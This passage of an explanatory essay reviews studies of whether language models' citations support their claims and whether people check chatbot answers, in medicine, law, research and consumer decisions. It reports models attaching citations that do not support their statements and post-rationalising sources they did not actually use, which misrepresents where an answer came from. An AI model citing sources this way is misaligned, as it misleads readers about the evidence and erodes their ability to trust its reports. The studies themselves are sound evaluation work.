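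Sixteen scientists compared OpenScholar's answers to 108 questions with answers that had each taken an expert nearly an hour to write. They preferred OpenScholar-8B's answer 51% of the time and the expert's 37% of the time, and called the rest ties. When OpenScholar used GPT-4o to generate its answers, it won 70% of the comparisons, while GPT-4o alone won 32%. OpenScholar's answers were at least twice as long as the experts', but length doesn't seem to explain the result. When the team shortened 50 of the GPT-4o version's answers to about the experts' length, the scientists still preferred them or called a tie 75% of the time.

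These preferences are good evidence that OpenScholar's answers are useful, but weak evidence that its citations are sound. The scientists spent about five minutes on each comparison, too little time to read many of the cited papers. In a sample of 59 explanations for their choices, 29% mentioned how much an answer covered and only 9% mentioned citations. Some scientists complained that OpenScholar cited outdated or less relevant papers instead of the most important ones.

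Ai2 has since built on the system. Its *Now in Nature* (2026) describes DR Tulu, which searches in several rounds to write longer reports, and a report-writing tool in Ai2's research assistant, Asta.

### Choosing sources in medicine

Retrieval matters particularly in medicine, where an answer may depend on one recent trial or guideline change. But a search can return a real paper that is too old or too weak to rely on.

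*Medea*, an AI agent for discovering treatments, includes a literature search to address this problem. It is built for research, not for answering patients' questions. A model extracts search terms from a researcher's request, and the program searches Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and removes duplicates. Medea then scores each paper for relevance and study type, and an OpenScholar module writes a report from the remaining papers.

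A score for the type of study lets the system distinguish a randomised trial from a report on a single patient, which a measure of similarity can't do. OpenScholar ranks passages by relevance and citation counts. Citation counts favour old papers as well as influential ones, and a treatment guideline may have thousands of citations by the time a new trial shows it is wrong.

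## Do the cited sources support what the model says?

A model can retrieve the right paper, cite it correctly and still misreport it. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from its own field. A model wrote that SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, covers time-sensitive knowledge, and it cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA. Every detail of the reference was right, but SimpleQA was designed to have questions whose answers would not change over time.

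Two projects, SourceCheckup and HalluHard, looked for this kind of error by using language models to compare thousands of claims with the text of their sources.

### SourceCheckup

*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested five systems in January 2024. Claude 2.1, Mistral Medium, Gemini Pro and one version of GPT-4 answered from memory, while another version of GPT-4 answered with Bing search. All five are now obsolete. A revised version of the study appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2025.

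The team collected 1,200 web pages, 400 each from the Mayo Clinic's site for patients, the clinical reference UpToDate and a Reddit forum where people put questions to doctors. GPT-4 wrote one question from each page. Each system gave a short answer with a list of sources, and SourceCheckup then worked in four steps:

1. GPT-4 split the answer into statements. For example, a sentence giving the share of men and of women with a certain gene variant who develop iron-overload disease became two statements, one for each sex.
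2. A program downloaded the page behind each link.
3. GPT-4 compared every statement with every page, so an answer with five statements and three sources needed 15 comparisons.
4. A statement counted as supported if at least one page supported it, and a response counted as fully supported if all its statements were.

Three US doctors judged 284 of these comparisons. GPT-4 agreed with their majority verdict 88% of the time, more often than the doctors agreed with one another on average. Another doctor checked the first step and found that all 330 statements in a sample came from the original answers and that GPT-4 had missed only six.

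Depending on the system, between about 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Only 40% to 70% of the links from systems without search worked. GPT-4 with search didn't invent links, but about 30% of its statements were not supported by any of its sources, and nearly half of its responses included at least one such statement.

GPT-4's unsupported statements must have been concentrated in some answers, with several in each, while many other answers had none. The answers in the doctor's sample had four or five statements each. If 30% of statements lacked support at random, only about a fifth of answers of that length would be fully supported, but more than half of GPT-4's were.

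Wu and colleagues couldn't always tell which source a model meant for which statement, so SourceCheckup passed a statement if any source in the response supported it, even if the footnote beside it pointed to a different one. This leniency makes the judge's mistakes more important than the 88% suggests. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts one in ten pages that don't support a statement. If an answer cites three such pages, the statement has a 27% chance of passing. An unsupported statement may well be true, though. The study measured whether a reader could confirm the answers from the sources provided, not how many of the answers were wrong.

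### How HalluHard works

HalluHard, which is newer and harder, has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. One legal question is whether a witness may testify that a mechanic accused of assault had planned to be 1,000 miles away. The research questions come from the abstracts of papers posted up to 2023. Half of these papers have more than 1,000 citations, and half have 5 to 30. The medical questions resemble written exam questions and come from guidelines published before 2023, including those from NICE, which issues clinical guidelines in England.

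Each conversation has three turns. The model answers an opening question, then two follow-up questions from a second model, which plays the user and reads the conversation before asking each one. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources in the text.

For law, research and medicine, a program extracts atomic claims that have a citation and picks up to five from each answer. It searches the web for the cited source in up to five rounds, downloads web pages and PDFs, and selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. A judge, GPT-5-mini, then decides whether the reference is correct and whether the source fully supports the claim. If it can't decide, a model with its own web search takes over. A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either test:

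hallucination rate = claims that fail ÷ claims extracted and checked

"Hallucination" here means that the citation does not support the claim, even though the claim may be true. A reference with one wrong page number counts as a hallucination even if the paper supports the claim. The hallucination rate is closer to citation precision than to citation recall, because it leaves out claims with no citation.

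### What web search fixes

Fan and colleagues tested two models, each with and without web search. OpenAI and Anthropic released these models in late 2025, so these rates are not for the leading models of December 2026.

| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
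| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search made the biggest difference in medicine and research. In medicine, it cut Claude's rate by about two-thirds and GPT's by about one-third. With search, GPT's rate in law and Claude's rate in coding rose slightly, but the increases were small enough that chance could explain them.

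For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report the two kinds of failure separately. With search, Claude's reference failures fell from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims and its content failures from 83.9% to 29.5%. The categories overlap because a claim with a bad reference normally fails on content too. Subtracting the reference failure rate from the overall rate gives the share of claims that cited a real work correctly but went beyond what it supports.

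| Model, research questions | Bad reference | Correct reference, unsupported claim | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Search removed most of the bad references for both models. But nearly half of GPT's claims still had a correct reference that didn't support them, almost the same share as before. This comparison understates GPT's improvement a little, because search also gave it many more correct references. Among claims with a correct reference, the unsupported share fell from about 66% to 49% for GPT and from 74% to 24% for Claude.

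One reason for the remaining failures is that the models often didn't read the whole source. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open directly from the links they found. The search results gave them only a title, an abstract or a short extract, so they had to fill in the rest from training data or by guessing. An abstract might report that a drug works, for example, but omit details of the dose and the patients.

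Claude also cited many more encyclopaedia pages than GPT, which more often cited research papers. Encyclopaedia pages are usually easier to open and summarise accurately, which may explain some of Claude's advantage. They help a reader who wants to confirm a general statement but may not help a doctor who needs the original trial.

A medRxiv preprint on newer models found that search doesn't reliably fix the references themselves either. According to Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026), Shin, Lee and colleagues had three models write 270 cardiology reviews with web search on, then compared all 8,050 references with PubMed. The share of problematic references was 11.5% for GPT-5.5, 29.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

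Only 0.6% of these errors were invented references, roughly ten in the whole study. In 77% of the errors, the reference had a valid PubMed number that belonged to a different article. A wrong number shows only that the reference is garbled. The paper the model named may still support the claim, so Yesil Science goes too far in describing these errors as citing real papers for claims they never made. But a reader who clicks the link will land on an unrelated paper and may conclude that the claim has no support.

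Yesil Science also reports that popular topics are as prone to errors as obscure ones, because the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.052). But a P value just above the usual threshold of 0.05 is poor evidence that there is no difference. Linardon and colleagues found a clear difference between topics in the share of invented references when GPT-4o worked without looking anything up.

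Wrong identifiers should be fixable. Shin and colleagues had a language model verify 270 references that experts had already checked, and it caught 60 of the 62 problematic ones, including all the invented references and wrong PubMed numbers. Its specificity of 98.6% implies about three false alarms among the other 208.

HalluHard's rates are also far higher than a typical user would see, because its questions are difficult and it requires a citation for every claim. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives error rates for ordinary ChatGPT conversations with web browsing. About 4.5% of claims by GPT-5's thinking version were incorrect, and 4.8% of its responses had at least one major error. For the older GPT-4o, these figures were 12.9% and 20.6%. These rates measure only whether claims are true, so a true claim counts as correct even if no cited source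 supports it.

### Follow-up questions, code and obscure facts

In law, research and medicine, the rates rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues think the models were building on their own earlier mistakes, since each answer is generated from the whole conversation so far. On the research questions, between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first answer turned up again later, so repetition explains only some of the rise. The follow-up questions may also have been harder, because the model playing the user had instructions to be specific.

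A user can avoid carrying some mistakes forward by starting a new conversation or checking the first answer's references before asking for more detail. This study did not test either precaution.

Extra reasoning helped some models. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% with a medium amount and 25.7% with a lot. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every setting. Models that reasoned more tended to give longer answers with more references, which gave them more chances to make a mistake.

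Few of the coding answers cite sources, so Fan and colleagues instead had GPT-5-mini, with web search, check each whole answer for packages, functions or arguments that don't exist. An answer failed if it contained even one. Invented functions and arguments were more common than invented packages. GPT-5 failed on 28.7% of its Python answers but on 62.0% of those in Elixir, a much less widely used language. Web search cut GPT-5.2-thinking's overall failure rate from 32.2% to 15.8%.

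In coding, the rates fell over the three turns. The conversations began with broad requests to build something, then narrowed to fixing one function or handling one unusual case, which gave the models fewer chances to invent things. The judge read the code without running it, so it could miss code that used real functions but gave the wrong result.

A separate experiment used 350 short questions about items that were either made up or real but obscure, such as works in small galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The art and research questions used the same templates for both kinds of item. On those questions, the models declined to answer more often when the item was made up and gave false answers more often when it was real but obscure.

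Fan and colleagues suggest that models guess about obscure papers because they have learned traces of them, but have learned nothing about made-up ones. This fits Kalai and colleagues' theory that models guess when a guess might earn a point. Fan and colleagues' explanation seems to conflict with Omar and colleagues' finding that models readily discussed invented diseases and laboratory tests, but those models were older, and the invented detail was one item in a realistic case description. Fan and colleagues made the invented item the whole subject of the question, which probably made it easier to recognise.

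An obscure real paper is more dangerous for a reader than an invented one. A search will confirm that the paper exists, but what the model says about its authors, methods or results may still be false.

### How far to trust the judge

Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours each checking roughly 120 claims from ten research answers. The table shows how often different judges agreed with the students.

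| Comparison | Is the reference correct? | Does it support the claim? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the students' consensus | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search, with the consensus | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE, an older checker, with the consensus | 94.0% | 81.8% |

SAFE checks claims against only the short extracts that a search engine displays. In one case it rejected a claim about particle physics because the extracts described the cited review too generally, while HalluHard's judge found the relevant discussion in the full text. A model that answers from search extracts has the same limitation. HalluHard's judge has it to a lesser degree, since it receives at most about 1,500 words of the evidence and could miss a sentence elsewhere in a long guideline.

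Most disagreements about support were over how strict to be. One answer attributed advice on helping struggling students to a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck and added sample questions that a physics teacher might ask. The students accepted the claim, but the judge rejected it because the questions aren't in the book. The judge was also sometimes too lenient. A human checked 100 of its decisions on legal claims and agreed with 86% of those about support. In one of the errors, the judge had accepted a general rule about puns in trademarks that the cited court opinion never states.

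If the 88% agreement also applies to the medical questions, up to 12 claims in 100 could be in the wrong group. Claude's true rate with search, measured at 29%, could then be as low as 17% or as high as 41% if all the errors were in the same direction. The examples suggest that the errors partly cancel out, which would put the rate closer to 29%. The finding that search helped holds either way, because the rate without it was 86%. But a difference of a few points between two models in such a test means very little.

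### Citing a source the model did not use

A model can also work out its answer first and then attach a source that happens to fit. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalisation. They distinguish the correctness of a citation from its faithfulness. A citation is correct if the source supports the statement. It is faithful if three conditions hold:

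- the source is among the documents the model retrieved;
- the source supports the statement;
- the source had a causal effect on the statement.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany, and the model retrieves one page that names Berlin as the capital and another about Berlin's nightlife. If the model takes the answer from the first page and cites it, the citation is correct and faithful. If the model answers from its training and cites the first page because the page matches the answer, the citation is correct but unfaithful, and the reader can't tell the difference. If it instead cites the nightlife page because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is both incorrect and unfaithful.

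Wallat and colleagues tested how often models match words in this way, using Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents. They had it answer real search queries from five retrieved Wikipedia passages. They then took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another passage and asked again. The added phrase gives no information, so a model that cites sources for their content should ignore it.

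When the phrase was in a random document, the model cited that document in 12% of cases. The rate was 57% for relevant documents the model had not cited before and 55% for those it had cited for something else. These rates exclude the 30% to 37% of cases in which the original statement didn't reappear in the new answer.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, and added a control. They compared how often the model cited a passage with and without the added words:

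effect of the words = share citing the passage with them − share citing it without them

In one of their examples, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. They added four words from this answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of an unrelated Batman television episode. The model then gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article on Ledger was still available.

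The table shows the results for the set of questions that Wallat and colleagues had used.

| Where the words went | Cited with the words | Cited without them | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant passage, not cited before | 52 of 371 | 0 of 371 | +14.0 points |
| Passage from an unrelated question | 40 of 371 | 0 of 371 | +10.8 points |
| Passage already cited for another sentence | 58 of 69 | 69 of 69 | −15.9 points |

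Without the control, the last row's 58 out of 69 would suggest a very high rate of post-rationalisation, even though the model had cited all of those passages anyway. That row includes citations anywhere in the answer, while the other two include only citations for the same sentence. Wallat and colleagues had no such control, so their 55% may also be too high.

For relevant passages that the model had not cited before, the effect was 9 to 15 points on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia and 3 points on a set based on other web pages. These effects are well below Wallat and colleagues' 57%. Counting the answers they left out would lower their rate to about 36 to 40%, so most of the gap probably comes from the different models and methods.

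Neither experiment proves that the models answered from memory. Qwen could have read Ledger's role in the right article, written the sentence and then chosen a passage number by matching words. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that confirming what a model relied on would require examining its internal workings. The tests do show that a citation can fail to show where an answer came from, at least in these two models. No comparable test covers the leading models of December 2026.

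Khan and Bhuyan also tested three versions of Qwen that other researchers had trained to search by rewarding correct final answers. Two followed the added words about as often as the original model, and the third slightly more often. The experiment was large enough to detect a change of about 7 points. This result is unsurprising, because a reward for correct answers doesn't depend on which passage number the model cites. SelfCite's reward addresses the problem more directly, because it depends on how much a statement relies on the cited text.

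Faithfulness matters less to a reader who opens the source and finds that it supports the claim, because the evidence is just as good however the model found it. Faithfulness matters more when the source is so long or technical that the reader has to trust the citation, or when the facts have changed. Suppose a model learned in training that healthy older people should take daily aspirin, and a program now gives it the newer guideline, which advises against starting aspirin. A model that uses the guideline will change its answer, while one that answers from memory may repeat the old advice and look for a passage that seems to support it.

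Writing first and looking for sources afterwards also favours one-sided evidence. In a large field such as nutrition, a search can usually find at least one study in favour of a popular claim. The citation will be correct, but the reader won't know if ten other studies found the opposite.

### Real sources that are wrong or weak

*When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026), a paper on health misinformation, distinguishes between whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose. The last depends on the type of study, how recent it is, which patients it covers and who published it. SourceCheckup and HalluHard test only for existence and support, so a perfect score on either would not mean that the sources were good enough.

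A paper can support a model's claim even though it has been retracted. In 1998 *The Lancet* published a paper in which Andrew Wakefield and colleagues suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. The journal retracted it in 2010. If a model wrote that researchers had reported a possible link and cited this paper, the reference would be correct and the paper would support the sentence. A checker that compared only the claim and the text would approve it. PubMed marks the paper as retracted, so a program that looked for the mark could easily exclude it. A copy on another website, or an old news story about the paper, may carry no warning.

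Outdated guidelines are harder to exclude because they usually aren't marked as wrong. HalluHard drew its medical questions from guidelines published before 2023, and its judge compares each claim with the source the model cites. An answer could therefore pass by accurately reporting a recommendation that experts have since withdrawn.

Weak evidence causes a subtler problem, because the source can be entirely accurate. A report on one patient who improved after taking a drug doesn't show that the drug works, and a strict judge would reject a claim that it does. But if a model writes that the drug "has shown promise" and cites the report, the judge could reasonably accept the claim, and the reader may take it as a reason to try the drug.

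A reputable source can also be wrong for a reader in another country. Wu and colleagues found that 85% to 93% of the links in their test went to sites based in the United States. The Mayo Clinic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the National Institutes of Health were among those cited most often. Drug names, approved doses and vaccination schedules differ between countries. A parent in Britain who asked when a baby should have a vaccine could get a working link and an accurate summary of the American schedule instead of the British one.

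A developer can limit some of these problems by letting the system search only a collection of current guidelines for the user's country. This is reasonable for a hospital, which can keep the collection up to date, but the system then has nothing to cite on subjects the guidelines don't cover. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (2026) proposes also checking each individual claim in an answer against the collection, because answers based on retrieved documents can still contradict established medical knowledge. This check can catch claims that the model added from memory, but not errors in the guidelines themselves.

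## Do people check the answers and citations they are given?

Readers who open a cited guideline can see that it is ten years old or meant for another country, but those who don't must rely on the model's answer. Several research teams have given people answers from a model, arranged for some of the answers to be wrong, and recorded what the people decided. Many participants checked little. In a large medical trial, people also did not benefit from using models that were usually right.

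### When the model gives a wrong answer

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, asked 90 people to imagine they ran a delivery service in a city and had to choose between two SUVs. The better vehicle was the one with more cargo space for its length, so every choice had a right answer. Each person made five choices. Participants were randomly assigned either an ordinary search engine or a tool running on GPT-3.5, which answered in sentences and showed no sources.

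In the first four choices, people using the model chose correctly 95% of the time and people using the search engine 92%, which is no real difference. Those using the model took about 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 for those using the search engine. The fifth choice included a Toyota 4Runner, and GPT-3.5 tended to give this car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. On that choice, accuracy was 93% with the search engine but fell to 47% with the model.

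Of the 51 people who used the model, 27 received wrong information about the fifth pair and all chose the wrong car, while the 24 who received accurate information chose the right one. Nobody who saw the wrong figure asked about it again. The model's users rated their results just as reliable as the search engine's users rated theirs, and enjoyed the task much more (4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.1).

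The experiment dates from spring 2023. Today's chatbots make fewer such mistakes and usually show links, so the 47% is not a guide to how often they mislead people now. It still shows that participants did not suspect a plausible wrong number, even though asking a second question would often have exposed it.

People don't seem to need visible sources to trust an answer. In a laboratory study with 21 participants, Sun, Ma and colleagues (*Trusting the Search*, 2024) found that people trusted health information from ChatGPT more than information from Google. The study used the July 2023 version of GPT-4 without web access, so ChatGPT had not looked anything up.

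### Sources beside the answer

Putting sources next to an answer could make people more careful, or it could reassure them even if they don't read the sources. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Catch Me if You Search* with 560 people in the United States. Each person rated the accuracy of nine answers from a mix of models on a scale from 1 to 5. Three answers were true, three slightly false and three badly false. For example, one question was what happens if you swallow gum. The slightly false answer included the claim that gum often blocks the intestines, and the badly false one included the claim that gum wraps itself around your organs and makes you laugh.

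One group saw only the answers. Another also saw the top three Google results for each question, and a third group had to run a search themselves.

| Answer | No search results | Results shown | Own search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Slightly false | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Badly false | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Search results made people more doubtful of false answers, and it made no significant difference who had run the search. Only people who searched for themselves became more confident in true answers. The improvement was modest. Even people who saw search results rated slightly false answers at about 3.4 on average, closer to "accurate" than to "inaccurate".

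This is some evidence against the worry that people treat any source beside an answer as proof. But the conditions were favourable. Participants knew their job was to judge accuracy, and about 91% of the search results contained a correct answer. The results also came from searching for the question, whereas searching for the model's answer might have found pages that repeat its mistake.

People who saw search results also rated the model lower overall, at 3.3 instead of 3.55. A company that helps users find errors may therefore make its product less popular.

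### How often people open a source

Links help only if people follow them. Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, gave 261 people one yes-or-no medical question each, such as whether traction (stretching the spine) helps lower back pain. Of these, 88 had an ordinary page of search results. Another 81 had the same kind of page with an AI-written summary at the top, which the researchers had set up to give the wrong answer to anyone who searched for the question itself. The remaining 92 also had a chatbot meant to teach them to judge sources.

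Adding a misleading summary to the ordinary page cut the share of people who opened at least one result from 85% to 64%, and the share who answered correctly from 66% to 43%. Across the whole trial, 62% of people who opened a result answered correctly, compared with 40% of those who opened none. Some of that gap must come from other differences between these people, because careful people probably open more pages and the group with no misleading summary opened the most.

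The participants received a flat £1 for a task of about seven minutes, so they had little to gain from reading further. People might open more pages if they were worried about a real illness, or none if they were only curious.

People were also selective about what they opened. About 39% of the result extracts said only that the treatment worked, and 19% said only that it didn't. Yet 56% of first clicks went to extracts that said yes and 2% to extracts that said no, with the rest going to extracts that said both or neither. Two of the three treatments don't work, according to the Cochrane reviews that the researchers used as their standard. Only 42% and 33% of people got those two questions right. The third treatment, melatonin for jet lag, does work, and 89% got that question right even though the summary was wrong there too. The harm from a wrong summary may therefore depend on whether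 it agrees with what people hope or with the other results on the page.

An earlier, much smaller study found the same lean towards "yes". Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025), in *Blending Queries and Conversations*, gave 22 people four questions of this kind, with web search on one side of the screen and GPT-3.5 on the other. They answered before and after looking for information and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

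| Question | Right answer | Correct before | Correct after | Confidence before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do antioxidants help female subfertility? | No | 64% | 36% | 1.4 and 5.0 |
| Do sealants prevent decay in permanent teeth? | Yes | 77% | 100% | 3.8 and 6.0 |
| Does melatonin help with jet lag? | Yes | 55% | 95% | 2.8 and 5.4 |
| Does traction help low back pain? | No | 59% | 14% | 2.1 and 5.5 |

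After searching, most people answered yes to every question, whether or not yes was correct. On the traction question, only 3 of the 22 were still correct, yet the group was far more confident than before. This can't be blamed entirely on GPT-3.5, because on the two questions where people got worse, at least 86% of them had used web search, alone or with the chat.

### Chatbots and medical decisions

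*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, which tested whether a chatbot helps people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden and very severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each. The options were self-care, a routine appointment, an urgent appointment, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the agreed answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

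Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK worked through up to two scenarios each, as if they had the symptoms themselves. They chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned 340 of them to GPT-4o, 343 to Llama 3 and 314 to Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The other 301, the control group, used whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or a trusted website, usually that of the National Health Service (NHS). Each group supplied 600 answers.

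The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Chose the right action, alone | A relevant condition came up in users' chats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

People using these models did much worse than the models alone. In each of the three groups, fewer than 34.5% of answers named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2% gave the right course of action.

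The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition (successes divided by failures) were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the chatbot users' answers named one, about 47% of the control group's would have. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

The drop from about 95% to about a third happened in two stages. On average, a relevant condition came up in only 69% of the chats, so about 26 percentage points were lost because the model never produced one. At least another 34 points were lost when a relevant condition came up in the chat but the person left it out of their answer.

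Much of the first loss seems to come from users leaving out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that users began 16 of them with only part of the relevant information. In 7 of those 16, the user added more symptoms later. One person whose scenario described gallstones didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two others told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which are all signs of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o recommended emergency care to the one who also mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

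The models also made mistakes. In one chat, a model advised a user in Britain to call an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

The second loss seems to occur when people choose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of these were relevant. The conditions that people named in their final answers were relevant 39% of the time, only slightly more often than the models' suggestions. Some people relied on the model's tone, including one participant who explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

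The 95% figure probably overstates how well the models identified conditions. An answer counted as correct if it named any condition on the doctors' list, and wrong guesses were not penalized. People named only 1.3 conditions on average, so a model that listed more would have had a better chance of being marked correct. The course of action is a fairer comparison because participants and models each had to pick exactly one. The models alone averaged 56% on that measure, about 13 points higher than the participants, though the gap for Llama 3 was small enough to be due to chance.

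These participants behaved differently from the car buyers, who accepted whatever GPT-3.5 told them. The car buyers' question contained everything the model needed, and they got one definite answer. The people with symptoms had to decide what to mention and then choose between several possibilities, which is closer to what a patient at home has to do.

The participants were acting out someone else's symptoms, and real pain or fear could make people more thorough or more hasty. The scenarios also covered common conditions, for which the NHS website is very good. A chatbot might have more to add for a rare disease. Despite their results, people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes.

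All three models are now old. Stronger ones might ask better questions, but Bean and colleagues caution that higher test scores may not carry over to real users. When they replaced the participants with a model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than people did. The simulated results also did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard, so a developer who tested a medical chatbot only this way would miss most of the problem.

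*A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* reports a more favourable result from a newer trial, though on a different question. The trial tested the P&P Care chatbot with 2,113 people in 11 Chinese provinces. Some had a consultation alone, and others first went through e-learning with the chatbot. The e-learning group scored higher on a test of health awareness (2.95 compared with 2.34). This suggests that a chatbot can teach people something useful before a consultation, but it doesn't show whether they could judge their own symptoms with one.

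### Chatbots that ask questions

If people leave out an important symptom, the model could ask about it. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) at Google developed a "Wayfinding AI" that does this. They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to ask specific follow-up questions, such as whether a user had recently had an infection or an operation.

In interviews, 8 of 10 people preferred a version that asked questions for at least four turns before giving an answer. But when another version put its questions inside long answers, only 1 of 10 people replied to the questions directly, and one participant thought they were rhetorical. The final version showed the questions in one column and its best answer so far in another.

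The team then had 130 people discuss their own health questions with both this version and ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order and without knowing which was which. The new version asked a specific question in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for the ordinary one. When people compared the two directly, they preferred the new version for helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, fit with their situation and understanding of their goals. They had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency, reaching their goal or which one they would use next time.

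Nobody checked whether the answers were right or whether people made better decisions. The layout changed along with the model, so the study also can't separate their effects. It does show that people will tolerate being asked questions, which is encouraging because missing information was such a problem in Bean and colleagues' trial.

The chatbot in Bink and colleagues' trial also ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it refused to answer the medical question. Instead, it asked people how they would judge a source and encouraged them to look up what others say about a website before trusting it. The misleading summary stayed on the page, so the trial could test whether this coaching protected people from it.

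| Group | Opened a search result | Answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary results | 85% | 66% |
| Results with a wrong summary | 64% | 43% |
| Wrong summary and questioning chatbot | 42% | 52% |

Almost everyone in the third group used the chatbot, for about three minutes on average, and most used it before searching. After spending their effort on discussing how to check sources, fewer than half opened any search results.

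I'm not convinced by Bink and colleagues' suggestion that the coaching may have reduced the damage from the wrong summary. They base it on the finding that the accuracy of people given both did not differ significantly from that of people with ordinary results. But the group given both was 14 points less accurate, and its odds of a correct answer were about half as high. The P value was 0.043, which missed the stricter threshold of 0.0125 that the researchers had set because they were testing four hypotheses. Missing that threshold doesn't show that the groups were equal. The 9-point advantage over people who had only the wrong summary could also be due to chance. The chatbot had no significant effect on confidence, the number of pages viewed or the number of searches.

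Some people liked being made to think, and the lessons might help in later searches, an effect that can't be measured in a single session. Others wanted an answer, and one told the chatbot, "this isnt helping, if i knew that i wouldnt need you".

### Warnings

A warning takes less of the user's time than a conversation. Most chatbots already display a line such as "AI can make mistakes". *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared this line with fuller warnings in an experiment with 500 people in the United States. Of these, 116 people saw only the usual line. The other 384 read a set of cards, each describing one risk with an example of a bad reply. Each set covered either general risks or risks to health, and some sets also explained how models work. Everyone then read the same five health conversations with GPT-5.2.

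The cards lowered average trust in models for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a drop of 0.45 standard deviations. Cards about health lowered trust more than general cards did. Explaining how models work had no clear additional effect (P = 0.07).

The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use a model. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Confidence was higher with the cards among people who knew more about AI, and lower among those who don't much enjoy analytical thinking. The cards made people less inclined to choose a model over web search for medical questions, but not for emotional companionship.

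Lower trust is an improvement only if people trusted the model too much before. Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether participants could tell a good answer from a bad one. A general warning gives people a reason to doubt every answer equally, and many people in Bean and colleagues' trial already failed to use a correct suggestion. The cards were also much longer than anything a chatbot is likely to show, and people couldn't skip them in the experiment.

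A warning attached to a particular claim can be more useful. In another experiment, with 120 people and the older GPT-3, Spatharioti and colleagues coloured numbers in the model's answers red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less. One group also saw the more probable numbers in green, and a control group saw no colours. On the choice where the model tended to be wrong, 26% of the control group chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colours.

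The colours worked because they prompted people to check. Among people in the two coloured groups who began by asking the model to compare the cars directly, 5 of 24 asked a useful follow-up question when the answer was right, and 15 of 31 did so when it was probably wrong. In the control group, only 2 of the 19 people who began this way followed up at all.

However, the researchers had made checking more useful than it would normally be. They gave GPT-3 the correct measurements for everything except the first question about the difficult pair, so its errors tended to appear in red and a second question would usually get the right figure. If a model were confidently wrong, its mistake would appear in green or with no colour. Even so, more than 40% of the people who saw the colours chose the wrong car.

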